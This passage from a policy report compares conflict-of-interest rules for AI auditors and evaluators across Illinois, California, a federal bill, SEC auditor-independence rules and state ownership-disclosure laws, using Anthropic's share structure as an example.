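A bill in Congress would impose the same ban. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, is a July 2026 bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. It would require a yearly compliance audit from developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Its independence sentence is almost identical to the Illinois one. Like the Illinois law, it defines "affiliate" but leaves the word out of the ban, and it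 does not define "financial interest", so the result for each of the four ties would be the same as in Illinois.

The federal fines would be much higher, up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If keeping a conflicted auditor is a continuing violation, a developer that kept one for 30 days could owe $30 million.

As a second check, the bill would require continuing assessments by a federally licensed IVO for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the conflict rules for these IVOs within 180 days, and to make them report their funding sources and how they earn revenue. The IVOs would also have to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

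The federal bill could close much of the gap in the Illinois test, which covers only an auditor's ties to the developer under audit. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, and could lose its licence if a later change compromised that independence. An auditor partly owned by the developer's competitor passes the Illinois test but could struggle to get a federal licence. The bill also applies its conflict rules to subcontractors, so an IVO could not avoid them by hiring another firm to do the sensitive work.

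How much the funding reports revealed would depend on the regulations. "Funding source" might mean only the name on the bank transfer, in which case the report in the worked example would list the private fund but not the holding company or Vance. A regulator could require IVOs to name the people behind each large funder, but the bill does not oblige it to. The bill also does not specify whether the reports would be public. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent IVOs are, giving outsiders at least a general picture.

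The Illinois Act lets a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements, including those for outside audits, are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer that follows the designated rules counts as complying with Illinois's rules. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and Illinois designated it, the federal regulations would matter more than the wording of the state ban.

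### California's two laws

California chose a flexible test instead of an outright ban. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, one to register AI auditors and one to designate IVOs.

The final text of the registration law, AB 1405, appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. An auditor may not take a job if it has any financial, commercial or employment interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest.

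This test deals better with the four ties. A parent's $1 billion stake would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, and it counts even though the parent owns the shares, because the test covers relationships as well as interests. Vance's stake would probably count too, but a partner's $15,000 in an index fund would not. A shared bank would matter only in unusual circumstances, such as when the auditor is close to default and the bank could decide whether it survives.

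The weakness is that the auditor, which wants the work, is the first to make these judgements. A state agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, but someone has to know about the tie to complain, and the law does little to reveal it. Auditors must give the state their names, contact details, qualifications, methods and a description of their services, but not their owners or funders, so the public register will not show who owns them.

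The flexible test replaced a stricter one. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version describes a ban, with an exception, on auditing a company in which the auditor has a financial interest. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months afterwards. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It still bars anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the company from auditing it for 12 months.

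A licensed accounting firm counts as meeting the independence rules if it follows its profession's own code and California's accountancy law. Those standards may be stricter in practice because they are older and more detailed. But an accounting firm and another kind of auditor could face different rules even if they had the same tie to the same developer.

The other law, SB 813, requires California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating IVOs by January 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) carries the final text. The agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest and whether it is independent of the company it assesses. An IVO should not depend on the company "or its affiliates" for its operations or management, whereas Illinois left out the word "affiliates." California's wording would count against an evaluator that runs on computers supplied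 by the developer's parent, but it does not mention the IVO's own parent or investors.

Each IVO must also report every year on changes to its funding that are relevant to its independence. These reports are useful, but the changes are hard to interpret without knowing the IVO's original funding. An IVO gives those details in its application if the agency asks for them, but the law does not require anyone to publish the application. IVOs can also redact their annual reports to protect trade secrets, and an IVO might argue that its investors' names are trade secrets.

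SB 813 does not require developers to use an IVO. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. If that happens, the details of the criteria will become important.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord has the earliest deadlines but the weakest rule on auditor independence. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, promising to use outside auditors or evaluators. The National Law Review notes that the Accord is voluntary and does not specify who qualifies as independent. Companies choose and pay their own auditors and don't have to publish the results. President Trump described this approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

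The White House announced dates for the companies' commitments after a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance with the Accord. None of these commitments includes a standard for the auditor's independence.

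Companies will choose auditors a full year before the Illinois ban applies to them, which could cause trouble. An auditor that already knows a developer's systems has an advantage when the Illinois work begins. If that auditor turns out to have a forbidden stake, the developer will have to find a new auditor or one side will have to sell. It would be easier to apply the Illinois test now and ask about parent companies and investors at the same time. The Accord does not prevent companies from doing so.

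### The evaluators' own standard

AEF-1, the standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, applies to individuals as well as organisations. People must step aside from an evaluation if they or close family members hold direct equity in the developer. The standard also bans pay that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on the developer.

AEF-1 is stricter than Illinois about staff shareholdings. In Illinois, an employee of the auditor who owns $1 million of the developer's shares can work on the audit as long as the report discloses the holding. Under AEF-1, the same employee has to step aside. AEF-1 also covers evaluators who test models, but only if they choose to follow it. The Illinois ban does not cover them.

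The step-aside rule covers only direct equity. That makes sense for the partner with an index fund, but it also lets a staff member work on the evaluation when most of her savings are in a private fund that mainly holds the developer's shares. The rule also doesn't apply to shares held by the evaluator's parent company or investors, because it covers only staff and their families. AEF-1's general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts might reveal these ties, but only if the evaluator knows about them and considers them relevant. The evaluator in the worked example did not know who was behind its largest shareholder.

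*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined published evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, including the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. When a report has no conflict statement, there may have been no conflict, or nobody may have checked. Illinois will remove some of that doubt for compliance audits by requiring the auditor to address staff conflicts in every report.

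### Would a stricter ban leave enough auditors?

The main objection to stricter rules is that too few qualified auditors would remain, which Brundage and colleagues also raised against a total ban on equity. Former employees of a private developer cannot always sell their shares, so such a ban could exclude them for years.

The drafters of the FRONTIER Act seem to expect a shortage too. Developers would not have to use an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with capacity to take on work. The yearly report to Congress would also cover the number of IVOs, whether they can meet demand, and what stops new ones from entering the market.

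Illinois's ban applies to the audit firm, while its staff only have to disclose their interests. The objection is therefore weaker here than it would be against a ban on individual shareholdings. An auditor can hire a former OpenAI engineer who still owns OpenAI shares, and can even assign her to audit OpenAI, though it would be wiser to assign her to a different developer. AEF-1's rule also keeps most experts available, because someone who steps aside from one evaluation can still work on others. Brundage and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for lead auditors, whose signatures matter most.

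Extending the Illinois ban to parent companies and major investors would restrict firms without disqualifying anyone because of their own shares. Nonprofits have no shareholders, so it would affect them little. Start-ups would find it harder to comply, because the investors who fund AI evaluators often also fund AI developers, and a small firm can't easily replace an investor. If the ban ruled out several start-ups, developers might have to choose between a few nonprofits and large professional firms, and those firms may have bigger commercial ties to developers than the start-ups did.

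A threshold would reduce that drawback. The law could disqualify an auditor if anyone with, say, 10% of its profits or votes also had more than $10 million in the developer. The auditor would only have to disclose smaller overlaps. Vance would fail this test on both counts, and the partner with the index fund would pass. The exact numbers are debatable. An auditor would also need to know its investors well enough to apply the test, but if it can't find out who owns 10% of it, its clients should know that anyway.

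The state agency that administers the Act must publish a report by 1 January 2029 and every year after that. It can use these reports to recommend changes to the law, including the wording of the ban. Developers should have hired their first auditors by the time of the first report. The agency will be able to read the redacted audit reports, but these will not show who owns the auditors, so it would have to ask.

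## The US loan rule for financial auditors

Illinois did not define "financial interest" or set a minimum size for one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has a rule for financial auditors, Rule 2-01, that answers most of the questions this leaves open. Its section on loans had to deal with shareholders who hold shares for someone else. The first version treated those shareholders as if they were the owners, and the SEC spent several years undoing the results.

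### Which interests and which people Rule 2-01 covers

Rule 2-01 begins with the general standard that an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt that the auditor could judge impartially.

Specific bans follow. In the text published by the SEC (2021), an auditor may have no direct financial interest in a client, however small, and no indirect interest that is material, meaning large enough to matter. Shares, bonds and options are direct interests. A holding through an intermediary also counts as direct in two situations:

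- The auditor controls the intermediary or takes part in its investment decisions.
- The intermediary is not a diversified fund, and the client makes up at least 20% of its investments.

AEF-1 allows the staff member to keep her savings in a private fund that mainly holds a developer's shares. Under the 20% test, her stake would count as direct, and the rule would forbid it at any size. The rule would allow the partner's $500,000 in an index fund, because owning 5% or less of a diversified fund does not count as a material indirect interest.

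These bans apply to the audit firm, to its "covered persons" and to their immediate families. Covered persons include the audit team and the managers above it. Other partners and professional staff may own up to 5% of a client's shares. Someone who inherits forbidden shares has 30 days to sell them.

Unlike Illinois, the SEC also uses the word "affiliate" to define who its independence rules cover. The client includes its affiliates, and the audit firm includes its parents and subsidiaries, so an auditor whose parent owned $1 billion of a client's shares would not count as independent.

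Probably only the rule's general standard would apply to Vance, the investor in the worked example. The rule bars a client from investing in its auditor and the client's directors and officers from owning more than 5% of the auditor, but she is not the client or one of its directors or officers. State laws generally require accountants to own most of an audit firm, and outside investors like her used to be rare.

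### The 10% test

The SEC's *Auditor Independence With Respect to Certain Loans or Debtor-Creditor Relationships* (2019) recounts the history of the loan rule. An auditor that owes money to its client has a reason to please the client, and an auditor that owes money to the client's most powerful shareholder may have a similar reason. In 2000 the SEC therefore banned loans in either direction between the auditor's side and the client's side, with exceptions for some ordinary borrowing such as car loans. The auditor's side included the audit firm, its covered persons and their immediate families. The client's side included the client, its directors and officers, and anyone who held more than 10% of its shares.

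The SEC first proposed a threshold of 5%. It chose 10% because information about larger holders was easier to get, and it thought the change would weaken the rule only slightly. The rule caused trouble because it counted both beneficial owners and holders of record.

Audit firms borrow a good deal, partly because they pay their staff before clients pay them, and several banks often share one loan. The same banks hold fund shares in their own names for customers. Suppose a mutual fund has 100 million shares worth $10 each. A bank holds 9 million of them for thousands of customers and has lent $50 million to the fund's auditor. The bank has 9% of the shares, so the auditor passes. Other investors then cash in 15 million shares:

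9 / (100 − 15) = 10.6%

The auditor is no longer independent, even though neither it nor the bank has done anything. If the fund's shares rise by 10%, the bank's holding gains $9 million, all of which belongs to the customers.

A breach involving one fund would also extend to the others in its group, because the rule counted every fund in the group as part of the same "client", even those that a different firm audited. At the end of 2018, 38 American fund groups had more than 100 funds each. An auditor with ten lenders and one such client would have had to monitor at least 1,000 combinations of lender and fund year-round. Replacing a disqualified auditor was not easy either, because four firms audited 86% of funds, which held 98% of the assets. A fund with no independent auditor might have to stop selling shares or pay for a second audit.

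### The Fidelity letter

In June 2016, at the request of the fund manager Fidelity, SEC staff (2016) promised not to recommend enforcement against its funds for certain breaches of the loan rule. The promise covered a lender that held fund shares for customers, an insurer that held them for its policyholders, and a firm that traded an exchange-traded fund's shares to keep the market supplied.

Fidelity could rely on the letter only if the auditor had told the fund's audit committee about the loans and had concluded that it was still impartial. The second condition is weak, since few auditors would conclude that they were biased. The condition on voting was a better safeguard. Before shareholders voted to elect directors or choose an auditor, Fidelity had to make reasonable inquiries about any lenders among the shareholders. If a lender could decide how to vote 10% or more of a fund's shares,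 Fidelity could not use the letter for that fund.

So the staff now looked at who voted the shares rather than whose name was on the list. In a footnote, they extended this view to a lender that owned the shares for itself but had given up its votes. Such a lender would still profit if a lenient audit raised the share price, so the staff were treating control, rather than financial interest, as the danger.

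The letter was to last 18 months. The staff later extended it until the SEC changed the rule itself.

### The 2019 amendment

The amended rule took effect on 3 October 2019. It now bars an auditor from having a loan to or from a beneficial owner of the client's shares if that owner has "significant influence" over the client and the auditor knows of the owner "through reasonable inquiry". The rule still bans loans involving the client itself or its directors and officers.

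A bank that holds shares for customers no longer counts as a **beneficial owner** if it has limited authority over votes and investment decisions. A bank with more authority can generally give it up, for example by agreeing to vote its shares in the same proportions as everyone else. Several commenters had asked the SEC to define a beneficial owner by economic interest, but its guidance is based mainly on who makes the voting and investment decisions.

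**Significant influence** is a concept from ASC 323, an accounting standard that companies use to decide how to report their stakes in other companies. Under the standard, an investor with 20% or more of the votes is presumed to have significant influence, and one with less is presumed not to, unless evidence shows otherwise. The SEC adopted the standard's principles without writing the 20% figure into its rule. For a fund, significant influence depends mainly on who controls the investments. An investor with 30% of a fund would generally not have it if the manager made all the investment decisions, but a much smaller investor on a committee with real power over those decisions probably would.

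To make a reasonable inquiry, the auditor and the client can look at the client's governing documents, ownership filings with the SEC, and other information the client has prepared. They do not have to trace every holding to a person.

The SEC also stopped counting a fund's sister funds as part of the client, which removed most of the 1,000 combinations.

The current rule keeps one limit on look-through from the old rule. The ban covers a lender that controls the influential shareholder, but not a lender that the shareholder controls or one that has the same parent. A corporate group could therefore own a large stake through its parent company and lend to the auditor through a subsidiary, and only the general standard could prohibit the loan.

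### The arguments for each test

The table shows the results for an auditor that has borrowed from one of a listed company's shareholders.

| The lender's stake in the client | 10% test | 2019 test |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, held for customers who decide the votes | Auditor fails | Auditor passes |
| 15% for itself, with no other tie | Auditor fails | Auditor probably passes |
| 8% for itself, plus two board seats and a large supply contract | Auditor passes | Auditor probably fails |

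The first row is the argument for changing the rule, and almost everyone who wrote to the SEC accepted it. Audit committees that receive dozens of false alarms may also pay less attention to a serious warning.

As the second row shows, the new test will often allow a loan from a lender that owns 15% of a company worth $10 billion, even though that lender has $1.5 billion at stake. The SEC argued correctly that its test would treat holders just above and just below 10% alike, but because the presumption starts at 20%, the test will usually allow loans from both. The SEC cited research in which the average holder of 5% or more had about 8.5% of a company's votes, so the typical large shareholder falls below both the 10% and 20% thresholds.

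The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, suggested keeping the 10% test and applying it only to beneficial owners. The banks would then have passed the test without auditors having to judge anyone's influence. The SEC replied that a 10% owner may have no influence and that a smaller one may have a lot. Both points are fair, but disqualifying a lender that met either the ownership test or the influence test would have been safer than relying on influence alone.

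Influence is hard to judge. The SEC gave the right to replace a fund's manager as an example of how a small investor could have significant influence. Later in the same document, it said that the power to end a manager's contract would not generally be enough by itself. A careful lawyer could reconcile the two passages, but an auditor that wanted to keep a client could rely on whichever one suited it. The SEC acknowledged that its test might pass an auditor who was not independent, and expected concern for reputation to limit this. However, rating agencies gave many unsound ratings before 2008 even though they had reputations to protect.

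The inquiry standard rests on the argument that a tie is unlikely to influence an auditor who has looked for it and not found it. This is mostly right about the auditor's state of mind, but the lender knows about its own shares and can mention them when it wants something. The auditor also has a reason to stop looking early, because it could lose a client if it finds a tie. The SEC was therefore right to reject a proposal to cover only owners the auditor already knew about, which would have required no search.

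Neither side had much data. The SEC could not estimate how often the 10% test had produced wrong results, and it knew of no academic study of the loan rule's effects.

### Changes since 2019

The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) amended Rule 2-01 again. According to Mondaq's *SEC Updates Auditor Independence Framework*, the changes exempted some student loans and small consumer loans, and added an influence test to the separate rule on business relationships. They took effect in June 2021. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) objects that the SEC ignored extensive evidence that firms were not complying with the existing rules.

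The SEC is reviewing the rules again, partly because private equity firms have started to invest in audit firms. In June 2026, its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied that the SEC meant to weaken the rules (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). His staff were preparing new answers to common questions, and he had said in December 2025 that there were no immediate plans to change the rules.

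### How audit firms track their staff's holdings

A large audit firm has thousands of clients and tens of thousands of staff, so it cannot rely on memory to spot conflicts. Rule 2-01 gives firms some protection when an employee breaks the rules unknowingly and quickly corrects the breach, provided the firm has adequate controls. For firms with more than 500 listed clients, those controls must include yearly training, internal testing and an automated system that records the investments of partners and managers. In a typical system, staff enter their holdings and the software compares them with a list of clients and affiliates. The firm then checks the entries of a sample of staff against their brokerage statements.

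The checks matter because people often fail to report their own breaches. In January 2000 the SEC published a consultant's report on the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. When the firm's staff were asked to declare their own breaches, they admitted 8,064, and 1,301 of the 2,698 American partners admitted at least one. Random checks then suggested that more than three quarters of partners had left something out. The rules at the time covered more people than today's do, so some of these holdings would now be legal. But the partners were trained auditors who knew that someone would check, so an evaluator that relies on unchecked declarations should expect to miss some financial ties.

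Bank accounts can compromise an auditor's independence as shares can, because a depositor is lending money to the bank. In 2019 Deloitte's Japanese firm paid $2 million to settle SEC charges that it had audited a banking client while dozens of its employees held deposits there above the insured limit.

The SEC is setting up a group to pursue misconduct by auditors, including breaches of independence, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. It has also approved budget cuts at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. The board's new standard for firms' internal quality controls takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

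### If an evaluator's lender or computing supplier owns part of a developer

Suppose a technology company owns 14% of a developer, supplies most of its computing, and has lent $5 million to an evaluator that tests the developer's models. The influence test works well here, because the evaluator would probably have to repay the loan or turn down the work. Although 14% is below the 20% presumption, ASC 323 lists large transactions between two companies and technological dependence as signs of influence, and this developer could hardly function without its shareholder.

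If the company gives the evaluator $5 million of free computing instead, the loan rule does not apply, because the evaluator has nothing to repay. The closest rule is the one on business relationships, which since 2021 has also covered shareholders with significant influence over the client. It exempts an auditor that is a consumer in the ordinary course of business. An evaluator that rents computers at the normal price would fit that exemption, though one that depends on a gift would not fit so easily. Renting should be exempt because few companies can supply computing on the scale that advanced models need.

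Even the SEC finds longer supply chains difficult. In a Wall Street Journal interview summarised by NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, Hohl said the complicated cases arise when an auditor's business partner relies on one of the auditor's clients. Evaluators will often face this situation because many software companies now build their products on an AI developer's models.

An AI rule should not copy the limit on look-through. Large technology companies have many subsidiaries, and the one that owns shares in the developer may not be the one that lends money or supplies computers, so the rule would have to treat the whole group as one lender.

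AI evaluators should not copy the light search either. The SEC allowed it because auditors faced a huge number of combinations and holdings that changed daily, whereas an evaluator that has a total of three lenders and suppliers and tests five developers has only 15 combinations to check. The public filings that auditors use are also less helpful here, because large shareholders of a listed company have to file reports with the SEC but those of a private developer generally do not. An evaluator that looked only at these filings could make a "reasonable" inquiry and learn nothing. A better method would follow from the SEC's view that auditor and client share responsibility for independence. The evaluator would give the developer a list of its lenders and suppliers, the developer would compare it with its own shareholders, and both would sign the result. Where the shareholder list shows only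 a fund or a nominee, the developer would have to ask who is behind it.

The SEC's refusal to exempt small loans also needs rethinking. Many commenters wanted an exemption, but banks and the biggest audit firms are so large that almost any loan between them would have qualified. Evaluators are much smaller. A $5 million loan that is trivial to an audit firm with $20 billion in revenue could decide whether an evaluator with $10 million in revenue survives. An AI rule could therefore exempt loans below, say, 1% of the evaluator's yearly income without allowing dangerous ones.

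## New York's and Illinois's ownership statements for AI developers

An evaluator that tests a private AI developer usually has no official list of the developer's owners. That should change on 1 January 2027, when New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners. However, little of this requirement applies once a developer sells shares to the public. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, six weeks before the requirement takes effect.

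### What developers have to file

New York's rule is section 1428 of its General Business Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The section is part of the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026. Illinois used almost the same words in section 18 of its AI safety law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, which also contains the audit rule.

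Both rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A privately held developer must list everyone who "beneficially" owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only current owners of 50% or more. The laws require names but not the size of each stake, though the states could ask for it on their forms. An owner can be a company or a fund, so a developer can name a fund without saying who owns the fund.

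Developers in New York file ownership statements with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew them every two years. In Illinois they file with the emergency management agency and renew every year. Both states also require a new statement when ownership of the model transfers or the information changes materially. If an investor's stake rose from 4% to 6%, the developer would probably have to report it without waiting for the renewal date.

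A developer that files no ownership statement, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, interprets the Act's larger fines, of up to $3 million, as also covering a missing statement. Wiley is probably right, because the Act imposes those fines for failing to "publish or transmit" a required document, and filing is a way of transmitting. Illinois's law has the same wording.

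The federal FRONTIER Act bill appears to copy the scheme. The U.S. House text has a much lower revenue threshold than the state laws, so it could require ownership statements from younger companies, which are more likely to be private.

### Whether the owners' names will be public

Each state must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Neither law requires the state to publish the statements themselves, so by default the list will probably not name owners. Both laws require the state to leave contact details out of the list, which would be unnecessary if it contained only company names. This slightly suggests that the list could include owners, though the drafters may only have been cautious.

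A public-records request has a better chance of obtaining the ownership statements. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts reports on safety incidents and on the risks of internal use from the state's freedom-of-information law, but not ownership statements. Illinois exempts five kinds of record, none of which are ownership statements. A developer could still object under the general exemptions for trade secrets or privacy, and an official would have to decide whether a list of investors qualifies. The New York office could also settle the question itself, because the Act lets it consider further publication requirements.

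### Anthropic's shares and votes

Before Anthropic went public, outsiders had to piece together who owned it. Amazon did not disclose what percentage it held, according to Fortune (2026). Google's 14% stake was revealed by filings in an antitrust case, according to a New York Times report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, discloses much more. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* describes five classes of shares.

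| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, with narrow legal exceptions |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven founders | No | 50.1% |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has independent trustees | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
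| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives Amazon 14.7% of all the stock after the listing and Google 13.7%, all in Class N shares. Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.9 billion to the value of Amazon's stake, but Amazon has no ordinary vote. Amazon also has notes it could exchange for more shares, which would raise its stake to 23.8% if it exchanged them all. It has chosen to keep a 12% ownership cap, so many of the notes will not be exchanged, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). (The cap presumably counts shares differently, since 14.7% is already above it.) If Amazon sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become voting Class A shares.

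By contrast, each founder owns only about 1.8% of the company, but a majority of the seven decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that their voting power does not depend on their economic stake. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity and could do so without losing control of the Class F votes.

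The trust's power over the board limits what the founders' votes can achieve. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders can vote on the directors whom the trust does not choose and on shareholder proposals generally. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### The thresholds in dollars

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that value, a 5% stake is worth $87.5 billion and a 50% stake is worth $875 billion. Few people have assets worth even $87.5 billion, and Amazon would have to more than triple its stake to reach 50%.

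These figures depend on which shares one counts. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* notes that Anthropic's headline valuation is diluted, meaning it includes shares that options and convertible notes could create. That valuation is $1.405 trillion at $78 a share, which implies 18 billion shares. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 14.7% of the existing total, so only about 13 billion exist. Counting only those, a 5% stake is worth roughly $64 billion. Neither state specifies which count to use, so a private developer of this size could argue that it did not have to list an investor with a $70 billion stake.

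The listing also removed the duty to name former owners. The estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, sold a roughly 8% stake in Anthropic in 2024, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If Anthropic had stayed private, its first statement would probably have had to name FTX.

### What "beneficially own" means

New York's Act does not define "beneficially own", and neither do the definitions that the Illinois General Assembly considered in May 2026. Anthropic's list would change completely depending on which meaning is used. The table uses the stakes disclosed in the prospectus and treats Founder LLC as a single owner.

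| What counts as ownership | Names if Anthropic were private (5%) | Names now that it is listed (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the profits | Amazon, Google | None |
| A share of the votes | Founder LLC | Founder LLC |
| Either one | Amazon, Google, Founder LLC | Founder LLC |
| Both together | None | None |

Anthropic's statement will therefore list no owners if ownership is measured by profit, and only Founder LLC if it is measured by votes. Founder LLC meets the voting threshold by a margin of 0.1 percentage points. If its Class F share carried 49.9% of the votes, it would not be listed, although it would still win nearly every vote.

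The seven founders and the trust might also belong on the list. Both states define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. If the founders are such a group, they have about 13% of the profits and over 60% of the votes, so a private Anthropic would have to name them under every reading. It is less clear whether the trust counts, because its share carries no profits and no ordinary votes. An official who thought that ownership meant control would surely want to include the trust because it appoints most of the board, but the words "a 50% or greater interest" do not fit the trust well.

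The states can still define beneficial ownership before many statements arrive. New York's office can adopt rules, and the Illinois agency can put a definition on its form. The most useful definition for spotting conflicts would cover investors who have either money at stake in a developer or power over it, because an evaluator could have reason to please either kind. Without guidance, developers' lawyers may use the best-known definition, which comes from federal securities law.

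### What federal filings supply instead

Under the SEC's Rule 13d-3, a beneficial owner is anyone who directly or indirectly has or shares the power to vote or sell a share. A person also beneficially owns shares they have the right to acquire within 60 days. Under this test, the beneficial owner of the family bakery would be the uncle, not his nephew, who gets all the profit.

Anthropic's prospectus lists executives with shares they do not own. A second Financial Express article on the filing reports that chief executive Dario Amodei's total includes 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable accounts called donor-advised funds. He cannot spend that money, but he has irrevocable permission to vote the shares. Chief financial officer Krishna Rao is listed with 9.5 million shares but holds only 153,960. The rest are options, some of them in a trust he controls.

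The test leaves out people who have only an economic interest. A limited partner usually cannot vote or sell the shares a fund owns, so the fund's manager counts as the beneficial owner even if the limited partner supplied most of the money. The test also often excludes investors who hold a swap, a contract that pays them the gain on a share without giving them the share. If New York and Illinois adopted the federal definition, Amazon and Google would count because they can sell their shares, regardless of their profits.

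Three kinds of federal documents use this test or a similar one. The first is the **table of principal shareholders** in the prospectus, which covers holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, as well as directors and top executives regardless of the size of their stakes. A listed company updates the table every year.

The second is a report by the investor. Anyone who passes 5% of a listed class of voting shares must file a **Schedule 13D**, generally within five business days, explaining how they funded the purchase and what they intend to do. Investors who do not seek control can usually file the shorter **Schedule 13G**. Those who already held more than 5% when Anthropic listed generally have until mid-February 2027 to file.

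The third is **Form 13F**, a quarterly list of holdings that investment managers must publish within 45 days of the quarter's end if they manage at least $100 million of listed shares.

| Document | Smallest Anthropic stake that would appear |
|---|---|
| State statement, if Anthropic were private | About $87.5 billion |
| State statement, now that it is listed | About $875 billion |
| Schedule 13D or 13G | About $36 billion of Class A shares |
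| Form 13F | About $200,000, if the manager is large enough to file |

Listing on a stock exchange therefore makes many of a developer's investors easier to find, even though almost none of them then have to appear in its state ownership statement. Lawmakers may have set the threshold for listed companies at 50% because they expected federal filings to identify smaller owners, which is a reasonable expectation for a company with ordinary shares.

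Securities filings are less useful for tracing Anthropic's owners, because Schedules 13D and 13G do not cover non-voting classes. Amazon does not have to file either schedule for its non-voting Class N shares, which were worth about $186 billion after the first day of trading. The shares do not belong on Form 13F either, because Class N is not listed. The ownership table in the prospectus has to cover only voting shares, so Amazon and Google could drop out of later versions unless Anthropic chooses to keep them in. The two companies' own accounts would still give some indication of their stakes. Fortune found that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, but that figure does not show what percentage of Anthropic it owns.

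### What an evaluator could check

If an evaluator of Anthropic's models received free computing from Amazon, it could learn from the prospectus that Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and disclose the tie without asking anyone. It could make the same check for the seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Clubic names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners.

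An evaluator with venture investors has more to check. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explains that the prospectus does not name holders below 5% unless they were selling shares in the offering. The founders each sold 3.4 million shares, making up all 23.6 million that existing holders had planned to sell, so no fund had to be named as a seller. Press reports valued ICONIQ Capital's stake at about $17 billion and Menlo Ventures' at more than $14 billion. Both are very large stakes for an evaluator's investor to hold, yet they are well below the 5% thresholds. From mid-February 2027, the evaluator should be able to look for such firms' Class A shares on Form 13F.

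The filings would not reveal Vance, the investor in the worked example. If she held her $2 billion in Anthropic through someone else's fund, Form 13F would list the fund's manager but not its investors. If she held the shares herself, her stake would be too small to require a Schedule 13D, and Form 13F generally does not apply to people who invest only their own money. The evaluator's staff could hold shares without appearing in the filings for the same reasons. The evaluator would have to ask Vance and its staff directly.

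The state laws also do not require evaluators to file ownership statements, so an outsider would still lack the information needed to compare an evaluator's owners with a developer's.

For a developer that stays private, the state ownership statement may be the only official list of its owners. An evaluator can ask the developer for a copy before agreeing to the work, rather than wait for a state office to release it. It can also ask for the size of each stake and the definition of ownership the developer used.

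## The Corporate Transparency Act and other ownership registers

No AI law yet requires evaluators to publish who owns them. The nearest substitute is a government register of beneficial owners, which many countries keep to help police and banks catch money launderers. Most of these registers list only people with large stakes, and many are open only to officials, banks and people who investigate financial crime.

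### What the US Act required

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. It required companies to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and reporting began in 2024. FinCEN counted about 32.6 million companies that would have to file, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report.

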